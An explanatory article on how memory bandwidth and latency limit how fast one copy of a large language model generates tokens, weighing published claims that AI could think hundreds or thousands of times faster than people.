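# Memory bandwidth, latency and the thinking speed of a single large AI model

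## How a language model produces text and what its hardware does

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of numerical settings learned from text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A model's thinking speed is the rate at which one running copy of it produces text. The model produces text one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. A token averages about three quarters of an English word. Memory bandwidth and latency usually affect the speed of a single copy more than the amount of arithmetic the chips can do.

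Writing speed is a fair stand-in for thinking speed because current models do much of their reasoning in writing. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes reasoning models as generating a long sequence of "thought" tokens before the final answer. Generating those tokens slowly delays the answer.

### The loop

Given a sequence of tokens, a language model computes the probability of every token that could come next. Software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. *What is your GPU waiting for?*, a primer from the Belgian chip research institute imec, illustrates this with the opening of Poe's "The Raven". After "Once upon a midnight", the model assigns a high probability to "dreary", the software most likely picks it, and "dreary" becomes part of the input for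 the next word. One run through the model, from input to probabilities, is called a forward pass.

Run literally, this loop would be very wasteful, because every pass would process the whole text again. According to *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind researchers, the work of writing n tokens would grow with the square of n in one part of the model and with the cube of n in another. The way to avoid this repetition depends on what happens inside a pass.

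### Inside a forward pass

The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters (the numbers set by training, also called weights), the list has 8,192 entries. The model has 80 layers, according to How To Scale Your Model. The layers share one structure, but each has its own weights. The vector goes through them in order. Layer 2 takes the output of layer 1 as its input, so it cannot start on a token until layer 1 has finished with it.

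Nearly all the work in a layer is matrix multiplication. A weight matrix is a table of numbers. The chip multiplies each entry of the vector by the matching entry in one column of the table, adds up the products to get one number of the output, and repeats this for every other column. In Llama 3 8B, the small model that imec uses for its estimates, a typical table measures 4,096 by 14,336. It holds 59 million weights, and the chip uses each of them in one multiplication and one addition per token.

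Tables of that size belong to the feed-forward network, the part of a layer that transforms each token's vector separately. Llama 3 8B has three such tables in each of its 32 layers, and together they hold 5.6 billion of the model's 8 billion weights.

The other half of a layer, attention, brings in information from the rest of the text. The layer computes three kinds of shorter vector from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, then passes on a weighted sum of their values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match better. Information flows only forwards through the text, so a later token never alters the keys and values of an earlier one. Serving software can therefore compute each token's keys and values once and store them in the KV cache, so that each pass has to process only the newest token.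 The work of writing n tokens then grows with n in the feed-forward networks and with n squared in attention.

The price is memory. A layer runs several attention computations side by side, called heads, and the cache needs, for each token of text,

2 × layers × key-value heads × entries per head × bytes per entry,

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. For Llama 3 70B that is 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2, or about 330,000 bytes per token. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, put the total at 1.3 GB for a text of about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB for one of about 128,000. The weights themselves take 140 GB at two bytes each. A long conversation can thus add almost a third to what the model has to keep in memory, and every further conversation needs a cache of its own.

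### Prefill and decoding

Because a prompt exists in full before the model starts processing it, the chip can push the vectors of all the prompt's tokens through layer 1 together, then through layer 2, and so on. Each weight the chip fetches is therefore used for hundreds or thousands of tokens. This phase, called prefill, fills the KV cache for the prompt and ends with the first new token. Training is parallel in the same way, as Ma and Patterson point out, since a training text is also complete from the start.

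The model then writes its output one token at a time, a phase called decoding. Each pass takes one token through every layer, reads the cache, adds that token's keys and values to it, and produces one new token. The new token is the input to layer 1 in the next pass, and it isn't known until the last layer has produced its probabilities and the software has drawn from them. Token 501 of an answer therefore cannot start until token 500 is settled, even if many chips are idle. Software can guess a few tokens ahead and have the model check the guesses in a single pass, a method called speculative decoding, but the final text must still agree with what the model would have written one token at a time.

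A user therefore waits first for prefill and then for each token. *Human-less LLM Serving* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the time for an answer of N tokens as the time to the first token plus N times the time per token. If the time to the first token is one second and the time per token is 20 milliseconds, an answer of 100 tokens takes three seconds, a third of it prefill. A chain of reasoning of 10,000 tokens takes 201 seconds, only one of which is prefill, so the time for long reasoning depends almost entirely on decoding speed.

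According to Lian and colleagues, the industry has so far aimed for a pace of 10 to 20 tokens per second, enough to keep up with a human reader. That target doesn't suit software agents, which call a model repeatedly with nobody reading along. Any time saved on each token lets them finish the task sooner.

### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

The Llama 3 models are dense, meaning that every weight takes part in every pass. Many newer models have a mixture-of-experts design, which replaces the one large feed-forward network in each layer with many smaller ones, called experts. A small routing step picks a few experts for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, has 256 experts per layer.

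A mixture-of-experts model thus has two sizes, its total parameter count and the number of parameters active for each token. Mixtral 8×7B, an early open example, has 46.7 billion parameters, of which 12.9 billion are active for any one token. All 46.7 billion must stay in memory, Patel and Singh note, because the next token may need different experts. Newer models use a much smaller share of their weights per token. According to *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026), GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 744 billion parameters, but a single stream of text uses only about 42 GB of weights per token. At roughly one byte per weight, that is less than 6 per cent of the total. The speed of one copy depends mainly on the active parameters, and the headline parameter count may be a poor guide to their number.

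### The chips

Most large models run on GPUs, which began as graphics processors, or on similar chips such as Google's TPUs. NVIDIA's B200, a data-centre GPU, has 148 cores on two pieces of silicon that software treats as one chip, according to *Nvidia’s B200*, a hardware review by Chips and Cheese. The arithmetic units in these cores can perform up to about 2.25 million billion FLOPs (operations on numbers with a fractional part) per second.

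The same silicon holds SRAM, a fast memory that takes up so much chip area per byte that there is little of it. NVIDIA's older H100 has 256 KB per core and a 50 MB shared cache, according to Baseten's *GPU Architecture*. Even Llama 3 8B, at 16 GB, is more than 300 times the size of that cache.

The weights and the KV cache are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of ordinary memory chips right beside the processor. Vertical connections through the silicon link the chips in each stack. An H100 has 80 GB of HBM and a B200 has 192 GB. A B200 can read from its HBM at about 8 terabytes per second, which imec compares to the contents of 11,000 CD-ROMs. During decoding, the weights and the KV cache have to be moved from HBM to the arithmetic units again for every pass.

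Large models do not fit on one chip, so operators spread them over several. At one byte per weight, GLM-5 would nearly fill four B200s, leaving almost no memory for KV caches. When chips share the work of a layer, they must combine their partial results before the next step, an exchange called an all-reduce. NVIDIA says its links between GPUs carry 1,800 GB per second, less than a quarter of the rate at which a B200 can read from its own HBM.

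### Bandwidth and latency

Those rates are all bandwidths, meaning the amount of data moved per second. Latency is the time between requesting data and receiving the first byte. Suppose a shop buys from a warehouse two hours' drive away. If the warehouse sends ten lorries instead of one, ten times as many boxes arrive, but the first box still takes two hours. The extra lorries help if the shop orders a season's stock at once. They don't help if the shopkeeper orders one box at a time and has to open it before deciding what to order next, because the drive then limits how quickly boxes arrive.

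Bandwidth and latency vary independently in real memory. In Ma and Patterson's rough comparison, a stack of HBM4, the 2026 generation, and a module of ordinary DDR5 server memory both have a read latency of 10 to 100 nanoseconds, but the stack delivers 1,638 GB per second and the module 51. High-bandwidth flash, which is still under development, would match the stack's bandwidth but have a latency of thousands of nanoseconds.

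Decoding speed depends on both bandwidth and latency. When a chip reads the weights of a dense model, it knows in advance what it will need and can request it early, so the reading time depends mainly on bandwidth. The messages between chips are small. In Llama 3 70B, the vector for one token takes up 16 KB, which a link of 1,800 GB per second would move in about ten nanoseconds. Almost all the time such a message takes is latency, which is why Ma and Patterson rank latency above bandwidth for the small, frequent messages of decoding.

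These delays add up because the layers run in sequence. At 1,000 tokens per second, a model has one millisecond per token, and with 80 layers that leaves 12.5 microseconds for each layer. A delay of one microsecond, harmless in most computing, takes up 8 per cent of that time. Shan and colleagues report that GPU memory bandwidth rises two- to threefold with each chip generation, while memory latency has not improved at all.

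### Serial speed and system throughput

"Tokens per second" can refer to serial speed or system throughput. Serial speed is the number of tokens per second that one stream receives, with each token depending on the last. System throughput is the number of tokens per second that a machine produces across all its streams. A machine that serves 1,000 streams at 50 tokens per second each has a throughput of 50,000 tokens per second, but it takes 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes, to produce one chain of reasoning 100,000 tokens long. A single stream running at 50,000 tokens per second would finish that chain in two seconds. The machine can complete 1,000 such chains in the same 33 minutes, but it cannot finish any one of them sooner.

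Total output and the speed of each stream can move in opposite directions. How To Scale Your Model calculates both for a 13-billion-parameter model on eight of Google's TPU v5e chips, assuming a compact KV cache and perfect efficiency. With one stream, a pass takes 4.2 milliseconds and the stream gets 240 tokens per second. With 64 streams advancing together, a pass takes 17 milliseconds. The chips then produce about 3,760 tokens per second in total, nearly sixteen times as many, but each stream gets 59, about a quarter as many as before.

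Announcements often give both the speed for a single user and the server's total throughput. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Breaks the 1,000 TPS/User Barrier With Meta’s Llama 4 Maverick* (May 2025) reports that a server with eight B200s, using speculative decoding, generates over 1,000 tokens per second for a single user on a 400-billion-parameter model. The same type of server reaches a total of 72,000 tokens per second when configured for throughput. Using that total as the model's thinking speed would overstate it by a factor of about seventy, even compared with the fastest single stream the server could offer.

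Predictions that AI will think hundreds or thousands of times faster than people are about serial speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an AI that fast a speed superintelligence. More data centres raise throughput almost indefinitely and allow more copies to work at once, but they do not by themselves make any one copy faster. How far the predictions can hold for large models therefore depends on what limits a single copy's serial speed and how much engineers can relax those limits.

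## The claim that AI could think hundreds or thousands of times faster than people

In chapter 3 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as a system that has all the abilities of a human intellect but works "much faster". By this he means multiple orders of magnitude faster, so at least a hundred times.

Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a software copy of a human brain detailed enough to think as the original does. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes his description of it at two speeds. At 10,000 times human speed, the emulation reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day (913 years, if the day is eight hours long). Bostrom also imagines a friend dropping a teacup, which the mind running at 10,000 times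 watches fall for several hours. That is somewhat too long, since a cup dropped from one metre lands in 0.45 seconds, which would feel like 75 minutes.

Long-distance communication would feel slow to a mind that fast. Light travels about a million times faster than a jet plane, so if a mind were sped up a millionfold, a signal crossing the globe would seem to it to take as long as the same trip by jet seems to us. Bostrom therefore expects fast minds that work together to run on computers in the same building.

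He contrasts speed superintelligence with collective superintelligence, in which many smaller intellects work together. This is the same distinction as the one between serial speed and system throughput. Speed helps most with long series of steps that must be done in order, while having many intellects helps most with work that divides into parts. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's notes on the chapter, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. Someone who ran at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner than one.

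### Who claims which factor

The highest figures concern brain emulations. Bostrom offers his speedups of 10,000 and 1,000,000 times as illustrations and doesn't derive them. By his figures, electronic components run about ten million times as fast as neurons and exchange signals about two million times as fast, but he lists these as advantages a machine could draw on and doesn't claim that a mind would gain either factor in full. The economist Robin Hanson, whose *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a future economy of emulations, puts their typical speed at about a thousand times human speed.

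Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, claim that existing hardware could run human-quality thinking 10,000 times faster than people think. They derive this figure by comparing transistors with neurons.

Estimates based on the measured speed of language models are much lower. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, to take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He explains in a footnote that this is about the speed of existing systems, which read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. If a page has 500 words, they write about 33 tokens per second. The reading speed is weaker evidence of thinking speed, because prefill is parallel. Amodei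 adds that larger models have tended to slow AI down and better chips to speed it up, and that the two effects had so far roughly cancelled out.

Amodei's later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), is less consistent. It repeats the range of 10 to 100 times human speed. He then writes that AI systems can operate "hundreds of times faster than humans", and in the same sentence that they would take ten cognitive actions for every one a person takes. He doesn't explain how these figures fit together.

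In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt forecasts that models in 2030 will think five times as fast as people, with a range from 0.5 to 20. He takes 380 words per minute as the human rate of thinking. In April 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 generated 370 words per minute and GPT-3.5 Turbo generated 1,200. He chose five because he expected the practical benefit of further speed to diminish from there, so the figure is a guess about demand more than about what hardware allows. He estimates that an operator willing to pay five times as much per FLOP could raise the speed to 125 times the human rate. He also warns against picturing the model as a "sped-up human", because it would have an odd set of skills and fail at some things that people find easy.

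*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, gives a similar figure. In September 2027, the leading company in the story runs 300,000 copies of its best AI at about fifty times human thinking speed.

The table compares all these claims using Steinhardt's human rate, which equals about 8.4 tokens per second. The last two columns give what a language model would have to achieve to match each factor. A different human baseline would change all the figures in those columns.

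| Claim | Kind of system | Factor | Tokens per second | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, median | Language model of 2030 | 5 | 42 | 24 ms |
| Amodei | "Powerful AI", probably similar to language models | 10–100 | 84–840 | 12–1.2 ms |
| *AI 2027* | AI researcher of September 2027 | 50 | 420 | 2.4 ms |
| Steinhardt, at higher cost | Language model of 2030 | 125 | 1,060 | 0.95 ms |
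| Hanson | Brain emulation | 1,000 | 8,400 | 0.12 ms |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Human-quality thinking on existing hardware | 10,000 | 84,000 | 12 µs |
| Bostrom, upper illustration | Brain emulation | 1,000,000 | 8.4 million | 0.12 µs |

At 10,000 times human speed, a model with 80 layers would have 12 microseconds per token, or 150 nanoseconds per layer. Ma and Patterson estimate that a single read from HBM has a latency of 10 to 100 nanoseconds before any weights arrive. A system that fast would need to work very differently from a GPU.

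### The clock-speed argument

Yudkowsky and Soares reach 10,000 from three premises:

- Transistors switch on and off billions of times per second.
- Even unusually fast neurons fire only about a hundred times per second.
- A thousand transistor operations are enough to do the work of one spike, meaning one firing of a neuron.

At the low end, a circuit switches a billion times per second. If matching the work of one spike takes a thousand operations, the circuit does the work of a million spikes per second. A neuron produces a hundred spikes per second, so the circuit is 10,000 times faster.

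The third premise only has to count the operations that must happen one after another. A neuron has something like a thousand connections, and simulating what happens at all of them could well take far more than a thousand operations in total. But operations that other transistors do at the same time make the machine bigger without slowing it down.

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, supposes that hundreds of transistors represent the strength of one spike, and that they must change state 1,000 times in series because the spike undergoes 999 interactions along its path, each affecting the next. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a very generous allowance, but it covers only passing on a spike, not the computation by which a neuron "decides" whether to fire. The premise is plausible but unmeasured. They know of no scientific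 consensus on how many transistors that computation takes, and say only that they would be surprised if the chain of unavoidable steps ran well over a thousand.

They also limit the comparison to how quickly human-style thinking could be done in principle, with modern transistors as a lower bound on what is physically possible. It doesn't predict how many transistor operations a full simulation of a neuron would need. On that reading, the 10,000 figure is not a forecast about any AI system. Yet the same page claims that digital minds could be overwhelmingly faster than biological ones "using only computing hardware that already exists in 2025". "Hardware" could mean the transistors of 2025, which do switch that fast, or the chips that manufacturers had built from them, which were nowhere near running a large model at 84,000 tokens per second for one user.

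The argument from transistor speed to thinking speed also requires that a mind speed up by the same factor as its smallest parts, a premise its short form leaves unstated. This premise would hold for a machine in which every part of the network had its own circuit and passed its result directly to the next. But a GPU has far fewer arithmetic units than a large model has weights, so it must keep fetching weights and reusing the same units.

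### Erdil's objection

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024), the AI researcher Ege Erdil disputes the unstated premise that a processor's clock speed is the speed at which an AI thinks. A GPU's clock ticks about once per nanosecond, but the GPU finishes nothing useful in one tick. On NVIDIA's A100, a chip from 2020, a read from the small cache closest to the arithmetic units takes about 30 ticks, and a read from the next cache takes 200 to 350. With the overhead of setting up each job, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes the A100 about 4.5 microseconds, which is more than 6,000 ticks. A multiplication large enough to keep the arithmetic units properly busy takes at least about 100 microseconds.

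Erdil then counts how many multiplications must run one after another. A typical large model has around 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications in series in its feed-forward network. He assumes that attention runs alongside them and adds no delay. At 100 microseconds each, 200 multiplications in a row take 20 milliseconds per forward pass, which gives 50 tokens per second.

One token thus takes about 28 million A100 clock cycles. Erdil's objection is decisive against inferring an AI's thinking speed from its chip's clock rate. It doesn't affect the premises about how fast transistors switch and neurons fire, or the allowance of a thousand operations per spike, because a GPU running a language model doesn't imitate neurons spike by spike.

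Erdil's figure of 50 tokens per second dates from 2024, and hardware has since passed it. It was not a physical limit, because the 100 microseconds allowed for each multiplication assume that the chip must also run efficiently. At the minimum of 4.5 microseconds, the same 200 multiplications take 0.9 milliseconds, which would allow about 1,100 tokens per second if nothing else slowed the chip down. NVIDIA reported just over 1,000 for a single user in May 2025. The essayist Gwern, in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, cites 1,500 tokens per second for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on hardware from Cerebras, a company that makes chips the size of a dinner plate. That is 30 times Erdil's figure and, on Steinhardt's scale, about 180 times human speed, which is more than Amodei's upper figure.

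Erdil would object to that last comparison, since words per minute ignore the quality of the words. He notes that GPT-4 took longer per token than GPT-3.5 but was better at any hard task, and that it would be odd to say it thought more slowly. He prefers to compare amounts of computation. By a common estimate, the brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPs per second, about as many as an H100, but uses 20 watts instead of 700. A forward pass of a leading model took between 10<sup>11</sup> and 10<sup>12</sup> FLOPs, so the brain's amount of computation could run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second.

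A commenter on the post replied that the 10<sup>15</sup> counts activity inside the brain, while a chip's FLOP rating measures results that a user can get out of it. The commenter also calculated that 50 tokens per second is about 18,000 lines of code per hour, easily a hundred times what a developer writes. Erdil granted that AIs can be faster than people but denied that they were ten million times faster, and he estimated that they write about twenty times as fast as a quick typist. The two sides disagreed less than the post's title suggests. His point about quality also applies to the newer speeds, since 1,500 tokens per second from a 70-billion-parameter model measures how fast that model works on tasks it can do, not how fast a more capable one would be.

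Yudkowsky and Soares also argue more generally that computers usually become much faster than people at a kind of calculation soon after they can do it at all. Erdil offers chess as a counterexample. In 1997, programs on ordinary computers could match the best human players only if they had orders of magnitude more time, and Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to play at Garry Kasparov's level. Another commenter disputed whether extra time would have been enough. Chess programs later became both stronger and faster than people, so the example shows only that computers can be slower than people for a time.

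### A circuit for every weight

An engineer who works on chips for running AI models replied to Erdil that the GPU is the wrong machine to consider. The brain has dedicated wiring for every connection, and a chip could likewise have one multiply-and-add unit for each weight, all working at once. A model the size of GPT-3 would need 175 billion of them. He estimated that an H100 has about 564,000, so the machine would need about 310,000 times as much silicon. He assumed the brain runs at one or two kilohertz and concluded that such a machine could be one to two million times as fast.

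He based that factor on the assumption of one clock tick per layer. His more detailed estimate allows ten ticks per layer, which at the H100's clock rate reduces the advantage over a one-kilohertz brain to a factor of about 175,000.

His basic point is sound, because very little of a matrix multiplication has to happen in sequence. In Llama 3 70B, a typical output number is the sum of 8,192 products. With enough circuits, the chip can compute all the products at once and then add them in pairs, which leaves 4,096 numbers, then 2,048, and so on until one remains after 13 rounds. At 14 steps each, Erdil's 200 multiplications need about 2,800 steps in series. If each step takes five nanoseconds, a pass would take 14 microseconds and the model would produce about 70,000 tokens per second. This is close to the speed the ten-thousandfold claim requires, though the estimate leaves out the time signals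 spend in the wires.

Erdil answered by estimating how much those wires would slow a machine with 10<sup>15</sup> units, one for each of the brain's estimated operations per second. At the H100's density, the machine would cover about two square kilometres. Light needs several microseconds to cross it, which would limit a shared clock to around 300 kilohertz, only 300 times the engineer's figure for the brain. If signals had to cross more than once per tick, the clock would be slower still. The engineer replied that nobody would use one shared clock, and that thousands of separate chips, linked by optical fibre, would each keep their own fast clock, with a cluster of chips for each layer. This doesn't remove the delay, because each token's computation still has to wait for signals to travel between chips, however fast the local clocks tick.

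The delay matters more for larger models. The machine for 175 billion weights would cover about 310 square metres, and light crosses a square of that area in 59 nanoseconds. Even if the result of every one of 100 layers had to cross the whole floor, the signals would be in transit for about 6 microseconds per token, which would still allow speeds thousands of times human. By the same calculation, transit in the two-square-kilometre machine would take 470 microseconds per token, limiting it to about 2,100 tokens per second, or 250 times human speed on Steinhardt's scale. A designer could shorten these paths by placing each layer compactly or stacking the circuits in three dimensions. Erdil thought stacking might be feasible at low clock rates because the circuits would give off little heat.

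Dedicated circuits thus show that the unstated premise is physically possible, at least for models of GPT-3's size, but not that it will come true. The engineer didn't expect anyone to build the machine, because the same silicon and electricity earn far more in slower systems that share their hardware among many users. If the machine processed a single stream of text, only one layer in a hundred would be working at any moment.

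Another commenter defended the clock comparison by comparing power density. A desktop processor gives off about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre and the brain about 0.01, so silicon can run a given computation at much higher power, and designers usually use extra power to run the clock faster. The brain seems to run well below the speed that other materials would permit. But like the clock comparison, the power comparison leaves out the time a large model spends waiting for data.

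### Gwern's case for much faster models

Gwern bases his argument on a programming task rather than on neurons. The Cerebras system finished the task in 1,500 milliseconds, and he lists ten ways to cut that time. More aggressive cooling and higher clock rates, chips with one model's weights permanently wired in, or optical hardware would speed up each pass through the network. Other changes would reduce the number of passes, for instance training the model to reason more tersely or designing a programming language in which a whole program takes only a few tokens. With everything combined, he "wouldn't be surprised" if the task took about 10 milliseconds, which would be 150 times faster than a system that was already fast.

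He offers this as a guess and does not estimate how much each change would contribute or whether the gains would multiply. He also doubts that anyone would need complicated programs that quickly. Still, his list makes it hard to treat any current token rate as a ceiling, and it shows that a model can finish work sooner without generating tokens faster.

Gwern's proposal is weaker evidence about large models, because much of the speed gain comes from making the model small. He imagines taking a language model that its developers have halved in size a dozen times and compressing it into a chip of raw logic gates. Taken literally, a dozen halvings would reduce 70 billion parameters to about 17 million. He would run ten such networks side by side and have another pick the best answer, which he thinks could match a model ten times the size. That would still be only about 170 million parameters,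 some 400 times fewer than the original model. Whether such a small network could write the same programs depends on how far training can compress a skill, not on how fast the circuits are.

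## Why each new token requires reading the model from memory

The tiny networks in Gwern's proposal would be fast partly because their weights would be built into the circuits that use them. A GPU running a large model has to fetch every layer's weights from HBM again for each token, because its on-chip cache is too small to hold them all. By the time it reaches the last layer, other weights have replaced those of the first layer in the cache.

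### The time per token

During a pass, the chip fetches weights and multiplies with them. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, assumes that these two activities overlap, so that the slower one determines how long the pass takes. For a dense model on one chip, with a short text,

time per token = the larger of (bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth) and (operations ÷ arithmetic rate).

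In each pass, the chip reads a number of bytes equal to the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. For each stream it advances, it performs two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition.

Take a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, or one byte, per weight, running a single stream on an H100. NVIDIA lists the chip's memory bandwidth as 3.35 TB per second and its 8-bit arithmetic rate as 3,958 trillion FLOPs per second. A footnote in NVIDIA's datasheet says that this arithmetic rate applies only with sparsity, a technique for skipping weights that are zero. Without it the rate is half as high, 1,979 trillion. The two times are then:

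- Reading: 70 billion bytes ÷ 3.35 trillion bytes per second = 20.9 milliseconds.
- Arithmetic: 140 billion operations ÷ 1,979 trillion per second = 0.07 milliseconds.

The stream gets at most 48 tokens per second, and the arithmetic units are busy about 0.3% of the time. Doubling the chip's arithmetic rate would not raise this limit. The assumption that memory reads and arithmetic overlap hardly matters, because doing one after the other would take 21.0 milliseconds per token instead of 20.9.

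Real systems fall short of this ceiling because the formula uses the memory's peak rate and leaves out the KV cache and the overhead of starting each job on the chip. According to *Memory bandwidth*, a glossary entry from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that overhead can be the limit, rather than bandwidth, when there are few streams.

GPUs with HBM4 raise the limit considerably. NVIDIA lists 19.2 TB per second of memory bandwidth for its 2026 Rubin GPU, and AMD lists 23.3 TB per second for its MI455X. The table shows the same calculation for both.

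| | H100 | Rubin | MI455X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | 3.35 | 19.2 | 23.3 |
| Peak 8-bit arithmetic (trillion FLOPs per second) | 1,979 | 17,500 | 20,000 |
| Time to read 70 GB | 20.9 ms | 3.65 ms | 3.00 ms |
| Time for the arithmetic | 0.071 ms | 0.008 ms | 0.007 ms |
| Most tokens per second for one stream | 48 | 274 | 333 |

On Steinhardt's scale, the H100's 48 tokens per second is about six times human speed, and Rubin's 274 is about 33 times. Both speeds are calculated from the makers' own bandwidth figures, which can change. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, NVIDIA lowered Rubin's listed bandwidth from 22 TB per second in September 2026 without announcing or explaining the change. At 22 TB per second, the same model could have reached 314 tokens per second.

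Faster memory also helps less if developers use its extra capacity for bigger models. Erdil notes that reading all 80 GB of an H100's memory takes about 24 milliseconds. Reading Rubin's 288 GB takes 15 milliseconds. A dense model that filled the chip's memory would therefore generate at most 42 tokens per second on an H100 and 67 on Rubin, a much smaller improvement than the one in the table.

### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

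Whether memory or arithmetic limits a job depends on its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations the chip performs per byte it reads. Decoding one stream with 8-bit weights has an intensity of 2, because the chip performs two operations with each one-byte weight. With 16-bit weights, the intensity is 1.

The roofline model turns this into a limit on the rate of work:

attainable rate = the smaller of (peak arithmetic rate) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity).

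This limit, plotted against intensity, rises in a straight line and then goes flat. It flattens at an intensity equal to the chip's peak arithmetic rate divided by its bandwidth, which is 591 operations per byte for the H100 at 8 bits. At an intensity of 2, the H100 can do only 6.7 trillion operations per second, 0.3 per cent of its peak. Rubin's limit flattens at 911 operations per byte, so a single stream uses an even smaller share of its peak arithmetic rate.

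Prefill is usually on the flat part of the roof, with an intensity of about 4,000 for a prompt of 2,000 tokens. Decoding many streams together also raises the intensity, because each read of the weights serves all of them. On the H100, reading the weights and doing the arithmetic take equal time at about 295 streams, the critical batch size. Up to that point, adding streams doesn't increase the time each step spends on the weights, but it doesn't make any stream faster either.

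*AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compares two small language models of nearly the same design, run on an Intel server processor with 8-bit numbers and one text at a time. BERT-Base processes all the tokens of a text together, while GPT-2 generates them one by one. The two need about the same number of operations for a given length of text, but GPT-2 took much longer at every length tested because it read its weights again for each token and so moved orders of magnitude more data. The difference should be larger still on a GPU, which can do far more arithmetic in the time it takes to read a byte from memory than a server processor can.

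### Fewer bits per weight

Quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, shortens the reading time in proportion. On a Rubin GPU, reading time limits the 70-billion-parameter model to 137 tokens per second at 16 bits, 274 at 8 bits and 549 at 4 bits.

Rounding the weights so coarsely introduces errors, but good methods can limit them. Patel and Singh describe GPTQ, which compensates for rounding errors as it goes and compresses weights to three or four bits with minimal loss of accuracy. AWQ protects the small fraction of weights that matter most, identifying them by the size of the numbers they multiply.

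Those numbers, called activations, are harder to compress. In models above roughly 6.7 billion parameters, a few of them are often about a hundred times larger than the rest, and a coarse scale that covers the large ones loses the detail in the small ones. Leaving them uncompressed hardly slows a single stream, because activations take up kilobytes while the weights take up gigabytes. The chip can fetch 4-bit weights, expand them and multiply at higher precision, using arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle.

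However, quantization can't keep reducing the number of bits for long. Gholami and colleagues consider 4 bits relatively easy to reach and anything below that much harder. Going from 16 bits to 4 makes a model up to four times faster, and going from 4 to 2, if it worked, would at most double the speed again.

Deleting weights is another way to read less. Gholami and colleagues report that developers can remove up to 80 per cent of individual weights with little effect on accuracy. The remaining weights are then scattered irregularly through the tables, and Patel and Singh say ordinary hardware makes poor use of this pattern. Removing whole neurons keeps the tables regular, but developers can then remove only about 30 per cent.

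### Experts read by one stream and by many

A mixture-of-experts model reduces the reading much further, at least when the machine is serving a single stream. For each token, the chip reads only the attention weights, the other shared parts and the experts picked for that token. At 19.2 TB per second, reading the 42 GB that GLM-5 needs per token would take 2.2 milliseconds, while reading the whole model would take 39 milliseconds. One Rubin GPU couldn't hold all of GLM-5, but the ratio would be the same if several GPUs shared the reading.

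The advantage shrinks when many streams run together, because they pick different experts. Erdil derives the expected share of experts that a pass has to read. Let s be the total number of experts divided by the number active for one token, and b the batch size, meaning the number of streams in the pass. If every expert is equally likely to be picked, a given token skips a given expert with probability 1 − 1/s. All b tokens skip it with probability (1 − 1/s)<sup>b</sup>. The expected share of experts read is therefore

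1 − (1 − 1/s)<sup>b</sup>.

With s = 32, one stream reads 1/32 of the experts, or 3.1 per cent. A batch of 32 reads 64 per cent rather than all of them, because some tokens pick the same experts.

The next table applies this to an invented model with 640 GB of experts, 20 GB of other weights and s = 32.

| Streams in the batch | Share of experts read | GB read per pass | GB read per token produced |
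|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 40 | 40 |
| 8 | 22% | 164 | 20 |
| 32 | 64% | 428 | 13 |
| 128 | 98% | 649 | 5 |

As long as memory reads limit speed, a stream in the batch of 128 runs at about one-sixteenth of the speed it would have alone. A dense model would read the same bytes in all four rows, so its streams would lose no speed. Sharing the hardware therefore slows each stream more in a mixture-of-experts model, and the model's speed on a lightly loaded machine is a poor guide to its speed on a busy one.

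Erdil's formula assumes that tokens are routed to experts independently and that all experts are equally popular. Some real models don't fit these assumptions. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, has a shared expert that every token uses, which should be counted with the weights that the chip always reads. When the other experts are unevenly popular, many tokens use the same few, which lowers the share of experts that the chip reads. The formula is therefore more likely to overstate how much the chip reads than to understate it.

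### The growing KV cache

For each new token, the chip also has to read the KV cache. With 16-bit entries, the cache of Llama 3 70B reaches 21.5 GB at 64K tokens (65,536) and 42.9 GB at 128K. The reading time becomes

(bytes of weights + bytes of cache) ÷ memory bandwidth.

With 8-bit weights on a Rubin GPU, the limit falls from 274 tokens per second for a very short text to 210 at 64K tokens and 170 at 128K. Each token already in the text adds about 17 nanoseconds to the time needed to generate each later token. An H100 could not process either of the long texts with this model, because the weights leave only 10 GB of memory free, enough for about 30,000 tokens.

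Generation thus slows as a chain of reasoning grows. Running more streams together doesn't reduce this slowdown, because the streams can share the weights but not a cache. Patel and Singh point out that attention during decoding therefore remains limited by memory bandwidth at any batch size.

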